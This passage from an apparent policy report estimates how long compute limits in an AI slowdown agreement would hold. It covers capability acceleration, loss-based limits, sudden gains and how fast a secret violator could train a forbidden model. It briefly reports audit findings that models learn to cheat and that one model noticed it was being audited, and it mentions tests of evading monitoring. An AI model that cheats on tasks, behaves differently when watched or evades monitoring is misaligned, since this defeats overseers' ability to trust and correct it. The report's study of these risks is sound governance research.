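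The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the method of Ho and colleagues. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passages that thezvi quotes. This estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these, was about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

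METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up, though other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August and took part in more than 90 percent of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the strongest internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. If capabilities are improving only twice as fast, either the employees are overestimating or much more work yields only a little more progress. METR considers the self-reports hard to interpret.

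The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. METR's summary adds that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. If he is right, a leak of Anthropic's methods would shorten the drift time for every other developer.

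This was the second acceleration in a short time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its baseline already includes most of the earlier speed-up.

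If capability starts growing twice as fast, the pace of algorithmic progress may have more than doubled. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with about 0.3 from better methods and most of the rest from larger training runs. If the total doubled to 1.1 while larger runs still added 0.25, better methods would have to supply 0.85, nearly three times as much as before. That would raise g from 6 to more than 150 and cut the drift time in the running example from 2.6 years to about 11 months. If better methods had supplied all the growth from the start, their pace would only have doubled, g would be 36 and the drift time would be 1.3 years. Both results are rough because they combine an industry-wide estimate with one company's index.

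The pace could also keep rising. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Suppose g starts at 6 and the pace of progress, ln(g), doubles every year. A gap of 100 would then last about 1.5 years, and a gap of 1,000 about 1.9 years. Lowering the limit tenfold would add only five months, compared with 15 months at a steady g of 6.

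Whether this acceleration would continue under an agreement depends on what the parties may still do with existing models. Under a ceiling on new training, Anthropic could still use today's models to write code and run experiments, so it could keep most of its present speed. It would not get the stronger assistants that might speed up its work further. Deleting the strongest models, or limiting the compute available to run them, would reverse some of the existing speedup.

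Governments would also need to notice if g changed. Ho and colleagues tested their scale on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. A warning would be a reason to look more closely, but weak grounds by itself for asking every party to accept a lower limit.

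### Smaller training runs and the size of the gap

The gap is as uncertain as the rate, and recent figures from Anthropic are relevant to both. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

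This makes it harder to assume that the gap in the running example is much larger than 100. Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, probably with some help from models trained with less than the 10^26 FLOP that the example assumes for full automation. Claude is still well short of doing all of the work, and the last part may take far more compute than the first. But if 3 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be enough for full automation, the gap would be 30, and the drift time at g = 6 would fall from 2.6 years to 1.9. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would then leave no drift time.

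Kaplan released the figures in reply to a proposal from OpenAI to use pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, as a shared speed limit for the industry. A lower loss means better prediction of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan attributes capability gains without a matching drop in loss to reinforcement learning.

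The threefold estimate of g covers only pretraining and so misses all of that improvement, which means the 4.2-year drift time it implies is probably too long. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, and Kaplan's comparison holds the loss constant rather than the total compute. Some of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 may have come from extra operations that a treaty would count. MIRI's separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would limit such gains for existing models, while an agreement that counted only pretraining would not.

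## Allowing for sudden gains that compute does not predict

The drift-time formula gives 31 months in the running example on the assumption that methods improve at a steady pace, but actual progress is less even. A new model sometimes has an ability that the last one lacked, even though its developer used little or no extra compute. Such a jump can come from pretraining, when a model passes some level at which the ability appears. It can also come from what people do with a model after pretraining, or from copying a stronger model. Each of these jumps takes away months of warning that governments were counting on.

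### Abilities that appear during pretraining

Some sudden gains occur because a model's steady improvement at single steps can greatly raise its chance of completing a long task. Suppose breaking into a computer network takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 95 percent it will succeed about once in 13, and at 99 percent about three times in five.

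The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that broad abilities can also arrive this way. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave figures for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code kept out of training. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing. New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and the burst of mathematical results followed an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. These are small changes in prediction. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next fragment of text a geometric average probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent.

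Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing what the models could do, and OpenAI was improving its post-training over the same years. Those improvements may explain the mathematical results as much as the drop in loss below 0.8 does.

Loss can also start falling faster without warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to start appearing at a loss of 0.70, which OpenAI would have taken another 17 months to reach at the old pace and would take two and a half months to reach at the new one.

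### Gains after pretraining

After pretraining, developers can improve a model with reinforcement learning, and users can get better results by letting it compute for longer before it answers. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Neither reinforcement learning nor longer computation changes the pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses and comparing them with scores on the company's capability index. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The losses below are therefore comparable only within a company.

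| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 15.5 points higher on this index than GPT-4o, which had the same loss. Anthropic calculates that Claude models gained about 15.5 points a year until late 2025, so the difference equals about a year of progress at that pace. But o1 came out only seven months after GPT-4o, roughly five months earlier than that pace would predict.

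Total training compute can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI did more post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI adds that post-training is hard to scale up quickly because it takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data. That should slow a developer down, but the developer could prepare in small runs over many months and then produce a much stronger model in one large run.

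OpenAI also made several versions of GPT-5 by adding post-training to one base model, according to *A week of new models*, a newsletter from April 2026. Inspectors who tested only the first version would have missed the later gains. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would cover the largest changes of this kind, but computation at the time of use doesn't count as training. Aguirre's ceiling on the speed of running models would restrict that computation, though he set the ceiling high. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that laws built around the scale of pretraining were missing the industry's turn to reasoning.

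### Copying from a stronger model

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. By this estimate, copying in the broad sense saves them about seven months. Besides using distillation, they can copy by adopting efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, training on the same practice tasks, reading researchers' blog posts, or stealing secrets.

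Copying alone is unlikely to take a permitted model far beyond the strongest model in existence. Under an agreement, the risk comes from a strong model that inspectors don't know about or that its owner fails to protect. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to roughly forty vetted partners. *A week of new models* reports that an unauthorized group got in the same day using a contractor's credentials. Nobody has shown that this group copied the model itself, but anyone who can question a model at length can collect answers for distillation. If they trained a permitted model on those answers, a government that looked only at compute records would see one small, legal training run.

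### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until the industry had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers would then set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date.

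He argues that loss stays informative for longer than ordinary tests do. The tests that challenged GPT-2 were mostly too easy by the time of GPT-4, and running most of today's tests on GPT-2 would make little sense. Loss may also reflect progress toward an ability that nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki concedes that loss misses the gains from reasoning, that companies measure it on different data, and that it doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The problem of different data looks solvable, since Microsoft has tested one of its base models on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819. A harder problem is that loss can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the minimum is. Near the minimum, the same fall in loss would bring a larger gain in ability than it does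 at higher losses, so evenly spaced limits would permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

Kaplan agrees that loss is a good research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the limit, partly because it ranks GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order. Developers could also easily raise their measured loss without weakening the finished product, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining or adding a second training objective, and customers don't pay for low loss. But a developer can lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or deceiving its auditors.

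Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed practice task can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, scored higher for misbehavior (3.19) than Fable 5.2, its largest (2.67). Kaplan treats this result as preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being audited. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

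The ease of gaming is probably the most serious of these objections for a treaty. A company that publishes its loss voluntarily has little reason to distort the figure, but it would have a strong reason if a government could halt a project because its loss was too low. Inspectors would then have to supervise how the company trains its models as well as what it reports.

### Comparing compute, loss and capability tests

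Compute provides the earliest warning, but it is becoming a weaker guide to what a run will produce. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no restriction on its internal research, 机器之心 reports. California's law and New York's RAISE Act both use that figure as their threshold. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

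Loss can be measured during pretraining, before post-training has produced the finished model. But the relationship between loss and ability isn't stable. The o1 model gained ability with no fall in loss. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast, but its capability scores did not speed up to match. To explain this gap, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they turn a longer answer into a better one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

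Capability tests come last, but they measure what an agreement is meant to prevent. They are least precise for the most capable models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval was this wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If an agreement had set its danger level at 40-hour tasks, that result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. The problem has continued since, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

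Inspectors could use compute to choose which runs to watch and loss to decide when to look more closely. If loss was well below the forecast, they would have grounds to stop the run and test the model before post-training. They could not clear a model just because its loss matched the forecast, since the largest gains might come later. Before clearing it, they would need to test the finished model's capabilities with as much computation per answer as a determined user could pay for.

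### The jump at Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of an unexpected gain. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. The review found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

The jump in general capability was smaller. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain of that size used to take about six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months early. Anthropic estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast if the new trend begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it begins with Opus 4.6. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

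Observers disagree about whether this was a single step or the start of faster progress. thezvi concedes that the public models alone fit a single step, but says that the unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic do not. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart, finds that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

The cause of the jump is also uncertain. Anthropic credits human researchers and is withholding the details. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but this doesn't show whether Mythos was one of them. A compute limit would have prevented the jump if it came from a larger training run, but if it came from a better method, developers could use that method in permitted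 models too.

Suppose a comparable method appeared under the agreement in the running example and put permitted models seven months ahead in AI research. The drift time would fall from about 31 months to about 24. At the sixfold rate, this equals cutting the compute needed for the danger level by a factor of 2.8. The seven-month figure comes from a result about hacking, so the four-month figure for general capability may be the better guide to AI research.

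If algorithmic progress also became 1.63 times as fast after the jump, about 15 months of warning would be left. If there were no jump and progress were 1.9 times as fast throughout, 16 months would be left. The dispute over Mythos therefore makes little difference to the warning time. It matters more for detection, because governments can watch a faster trend develop over several models, while a jump happens in a single model.

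### Setting a reserve and a test schedule

Anyone estimating warning time should begin with a range. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past results to test six ways of forecasting what AI agents can do. Their summary for Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a low and a high forecast for each benchmark. The high forecast assumes that developers have worked harder on the tools and prompts around the model. It is the relevant one for a danger level, since somebody will eventually do that work.

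In the running example, yearly improvement of 3-fold to 16-fold gives a drift time of 50 to 20 months. If we subtract seven months, the size of the Mythos jump in exploiting flaws, as a reserve for jumps, the range becomes 43 to 13 months. This may count some progress twice, because researchers measured the yearly rate over a period that included earlier jumps. But an average rate doesn't show when jumps will happen, and a jump just before the danger level does the most harm.

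The parties could instead build the reserve into the limit by lowering it by a factor of 2.8, from 10^24 to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This would offset one jump of this size whenever it came. A reserve expressed as a factor also stays valid if the pace of improvement changes, even though the equivalent time changes. At a 36-fold yearly improvement, a factor of 2.8 equals only three and a half months of progress.

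Governments also have to decide how close to danger they will let permitted models come before they tighten the limit. That distance has to cover a jump, ordinary progress between tests, and the time needed to act:

Drift time left when tightening starts = reserve + test interval + time to test and report + response delay

The parties should start tightening when 14 months are left, the sum of a seven-month reserve, two months between tests, one month to report and four months to respond. In the running example, that point comes about 17 months after the agreement begins, or only 6 months after if yearly improvement is 16-fold. The interval between tests should be much shorter than the reserve. If tests were seven months apart, ordinary progress could use up a seven-month reserve between tests, leaving nothing for a sudden gain.

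Testing on a fixed schedule may be too slow, even at short intervals. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Inspectors who came every three months could miss a leading model. It would be safer to test every strong new model, and every large round of post-training, before the developer uses the resulting model in its own research.

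Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* reports that Amodei has proposed something similar, in which developers would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. The wait could grow as models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to resident outside evaluators, who could examine models before release. Two weeks is enough for standard tests, but probably not for finding an unexpected ability.

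### Why past jumps are a weak guide

The record of past jumps is very short. If o1 and Mythos Preview are the only two, and the next jump comes from the same distribution, it has a one-in-three chance of being the largest so far. Tracking progress by release dates also misses models that are still internal. In August 2026 Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. By November its best internal model scored 186.3 on the capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. That gap is about three months of progress at the recent pace, and a reserve based on public models would leave it out.

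AI itself may cause future jumps. Anthropic attributes the Mythos gains to people, but Pachocki thinks AI could make many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. Several jumps might then come close together, and a seven-month reserve covers only one. Three seven-month jumps would cut the drift time in the running example from 31 months to 10, but the parties would need 14 months to tighten the limit safely.

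## Estimating how fast a secret violator could reach the danger level

A government that secretly breaks the agreement can train a model with the full 10^26 FLOP that the danger level requires in the running example, without waiting for algorithmic progress to bring that level within the limit. Before the training run, it has to gather chips, build or convert a site for them, and do research and trial runs. After the run, it has to post-train the model. Breakout time is the total time these stages take, minus the time the violator saves by doing some of the work in parallel or finishing it before the agreement begins.

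### How long the main run takes

The main run is the one stage that a simple formula can time:

Time for the main run = compute needed ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. They reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

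| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 1,500,000 | 5 hours | 1.9 days | 19 days |

Even these times may be overestimates. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project with about 27 million H100-equivalents could perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 1.3 × 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, three times the rate in the table. An H100 can work that fast only with less precise numbers, but a violator that trained its model this way would finish the 29-day run in 9 days.

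In the example that introduced the margin, inspectors needed five months to establish a violation. At that pace, the model would have been finished for months by the time they found it. Most of the warning therefore has to come from the earlier stages, when the violator is diverting chips and connecting them to a power supply. Trial runs that use three times as much compute as the main run would add another 87 days on the same 100,000 chips.

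### How fast a violator could gather chips

Smuggling into China shows how quickly chips can move despite export restrictions. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

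Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of the traffic, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The weakest input is the share that investigators and journalists noticed, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

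About 480,000 of these H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, or 40,000 a month, through many smugglers serving many customers. A violator who obtained all of them could collect 100,000 in two and a half months. The largest case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro, involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

A violator also has to choose how many chips to collect, because a larger stock takes longer to gather but finishes the run sooner. At 40,000 chips a month, the quickest way to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP is to collect about 62,000. Gathering them takes a month and a half, and so does the run. Waiting for 500,000 chips would stretch the total to more than a year. If the danger level were 10^27 FLOP, the best number would be about 195,000 chips, for a total of almost ten months. Raising the danger level tenfold therefore only triples the time for these two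 stages.

These estimates hold the smuggling rate at its 2025 level, but an agreement would probably lower it because the United States and China would both count chips as they left the factory. Governments could also do more to reduce smuggling without an agreement, for example by requiring foreign buyers to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as the think tank CNAS (2025) has suggested. Chips that a party hides before the counting starts are a bigger worry.

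### How many chips a violator could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's records of who owns the world's advanced AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips, the records trace 15.7 million to a company. Another 1.12 million are in China without a named owner, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

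The million is a judgment about how successful further tracing would be. It would be too low if a government hid chips whose owner is known, for example by ordering a domestic company to move some of its chips elsewhere and leave them out of its declaration. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular data centers, although it looked only for large ones and only in public sources. On the other hand, most chips without a known owner are probably doing ordinary commercial work in many places, and a violator would have to bring them together or link them.

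*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, estimates how much computing power China could hide. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's effort and the American effort to stop it are competent. With 80 percent confidence, it estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, which does not account for the chance that the United States detects the project.

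In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The writers chose that figure for the story, and it is a third of their own median. They say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips | 5 percent | Chips left over after tracing owners |
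| Epoch AI, smuggling to China through 2025 | 660,000 | 3 percent | Indictments, press reports and dealer counts |
| Plan A, median for 2029 | 1.5 million | 0.75 percent | Model of a year of diversion before the deal |
| Plan A, story branch | 500,000 | 0.25 percent | Assumption |

Popular accounts of the plan use rounder numbers. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the traceable share at 98.5 percent in *Introducing Plan A*, explaining that the largest data centers are too big to hide and that sales records from Nvidia and the chip factories would show where most other chips went. The remaining 1.5 percent would be 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029, slightly above the top of the group's own range.

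The estimates are of different kinds but close enough for planning. Each is at least five times the 100,000 chips needed to complete the running example's main run in 29 days. Governments should assume that a determined state could hide enough chips for one forbidden run. How much research it could also do with them remains uncertain.

### Why Plan A expects a hidden project to take a decade

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects a violator with the hidden 1.5 percent to need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. By the formula above, the 500,000 chips in the story could perform 10^26 FLOP in six days.

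The two figures are based on different amounts of work. In the running example, today's methods are good enough to reach the danger level, so the violator already knows what to do. Plan A is about much more capable AI, and its hidden project has to do the research as well. In the group's model, the pace of that research depends largely on computing power, which is needed to test ideas. Just before the deal, half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, 200 times as many as the hidden project has.

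A larger compute requirement would also lengthen the main run. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls that Agent-5, a fictional superhuman AI in the group's earlier scenario, took 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop. At 40 percent utilization, 500,000 H100-equivalents would take more than six years to perform that much computation, and 1.5 million would take about two.

In the same comments, a member of the Plan A team estimates that a covert project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team gives such a project a 10 percent chance of surpassing top human experts undetected before 2040. The chance that a covert project would be fast enough is higher, because the 10 percent excludes cases where the project is caught first.

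The estimate would fail if someone discovered a far more efficient method. Critics of the plan point to the human brain, which by a common estimate performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as one H100. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would therefore have enough computing power for over a million brains if it knew how to build them. The team replies that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that sudden design changes that work with little compute have been rare. That rarity is reasonable evidence against such a discovery in any given year, but weaker evidence against one over a decade, particularly with AI doing some of the searching.

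The ten-year estimate applies to a violator that begins far from the danger level and has to do most of the research alone. A government should therefore not use it for an agreement whose danger level may be reachable with known methods.

### Adding up the stages

Nobody has published measured times for every stage, but the 12-month breakout used earlier can serve as an example. Suppose the violator gathers 100,000 H100-equivalents at the 2025 smuggling rate and completes the stages one after another.

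| Stage | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips | 2.5 | Smuggling to China in 2025 |
| Converting a site | 3 | Assumption |
| Research and trial runs | 3.5 | Assumption |
| Main run | 1 | Formula |
| Post-training | 2 | Assumption |
| Total | 12 | |

The site needs a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit into roughly 2,000 square meters, so 100,000 would need about 100 megawatts. Building a new power supply of that size could take much longer than three months. A violator might instead convert an existing data center or spread the chips across several. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists ways other governments might find such projects.

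The order of events matters more than the length of any one stage. If the violator hides its chips and prepares the site before the agreement takes effect, as China does in Plan A, its first violation is the false declaration it makes on joining, and it then needs only 6.5 more months to reach the danger level. If detection takes five months and the response four, the margin falls from 3 months to minus 2.5, meaning the response finishes 2.5 months too late.

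A violator could also start research early, using permitted training runs to rehearse methods for the forbidden one. MIRI's ban on research into better methods is partly meant to prevent this. Without such a ban, a well-prepared violator might have only the main run and post-training left, which take three months in the example. If inspectors began looking on the day the run started and took the five months assumed for detection, they would find the model two months after it was finished.

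### What shortens the path

The table assumes that the violator trains a new model from scratch. A state whose companies already own strong models could secretly keep copies of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An order to delete the weights would be hard to verify, since the state could evade it by hiding a single copy. Suppose the stored model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and all of that progress carries over. The violator would then need only the other half of the 10^26 FLOP, which would save about two weeks of the main run. The stored model would save more time if the violator used it to assist with research and to generate answers for training other models.

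A government without a leading AI company can start from downloadable models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A violator gains less from these than from the strongest stored weights, but it can get them without theft, and inspectors cannot tell from the download alone what it plans to do with them.

Better methods reduce the chips a violator needs as well as the time. With a leaked method worth a factor of 2.8 in compute, as much as the seven-month jump at Mythos Preview, the violator could finish the main run in the same 29 days on 36,000 H100-equivalents, provided the method worked for AI research. A year of ordinary progress at the sixfold rate would, on its own, reduce the number to about 17,000. Needing fewer chips also means a smaller site and less time spent collecting them, so one leak can shorten several stages.

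For this reason, people who favor a slowdown disagree about whether to restrict methods or chips. In the discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, one reader wanted penalties for sharing machine learning advances, arguing that the field has grown largely because researchers give their discoveries away. The reader's main example is Google's publication of the Transformer. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their research, but it limits how fast they may find better methods and lets them improve their models mainly with more computing power. The reasoning is that a hidden project can copy a published method but not a data center. Another participant would let methods improve and keep chips scarce, which might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

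Each approach could help a violator in a different way. Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows to 200 million H100-equivalents, and a violator that diverts 0.75 percent of them gets 1.5 million. The same share of today's stock would be about 150,000. But a shortage of chips becomes less of a barrier if methods keep improving and everyone can read about them. A new model design can be described in a paper, while a large library of practice tasks or software tuned to particular chips is harder to pass on. Plan A would have regulators steer companies toward advances that are harder to pass on.

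AI help shortens only some stages. If a model doubles the speed of research and post-training in the table, those stages take 2.75 months instead of 5.5, and the breakout time falls from 12 months to 9.25, leaving a margin of about a week. The breakout time fell further in the earlier example, to six months, because there the AI doubled the speed of the whole project. A research assistant does little to speed up chip deliveries or a training run that already has its full share of hardware. But if the violator has gathered its chips and prepared its site in advance, the same help cuts the breakout time from 6.5 months to 3.75.

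The violator also has to run the assistant somewhere. The Plan A team expects that monitoring of legal data centers would make it hard to secretly use permitted models for forbidden research. Running a stored or downloaded model on hidden chips avoids that monitoring, but the chips running the assistant can't be used for trial runs.

### Gan's model of a rival catching up

The stage table uses a guess for how long research takes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the research itself. In the model, two countries agree to pause, but the one that is behind secretly continues. Gan calculates how long that country takes to catch up with the paused leader.

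The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, called a. Diffusion, meaning the spread of ideas from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, called δ. If G is the gap in capability between the countries (a different quantity from the compute gap in the drift-time formula), the follower's monthly progress is a + δG. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives:

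T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the gap is 100 points. A follower with δ of about 13.2 percent and a of about 3.4 points starts by gaining 16.6 points a month, 13.2 of them from diffusion. At that pace, it would close the gap in six months, which is what a six-month lag means. But its pace slows as the gap closes, because there is less to copy. It gains 10 points a month when 50 points remain, and 3.4 a month just before the end. Here u is 3.9, and the formula gives 12 months to close the gap.

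Gan's model takes two inputs from the AI Futures Project, the 12-month figure and a lag of four to eight months, and calculates how much diffusion would make them consistent. Diffusion has to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress at the start if the lag is four months, 80 percent if it is six, and 58 percent if it is eight. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. The model therefore explains why catching up could take twice as long as the lag suggests, but it is not evidence that catching up would take that long.

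Gan's full version also lets research accelerate, because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up further work. In that version, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The simple formula would give about 16 months with those values, but acceleration brings the result back to 12.

A follower that relies less on the leader takes less time to catch up. Gan varies where the follower's progress comes from while keeping the six-month lag fixed. The follower's initial speed is also the same in every row below except the last.

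| Initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61 percent | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, less than its lag, because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. If two countries are six months apart on every public test, the time the one behind needs to catch up can still vary almost threefold, depending on its compute. All of these times shrink as a pause continues and compute accumulates.

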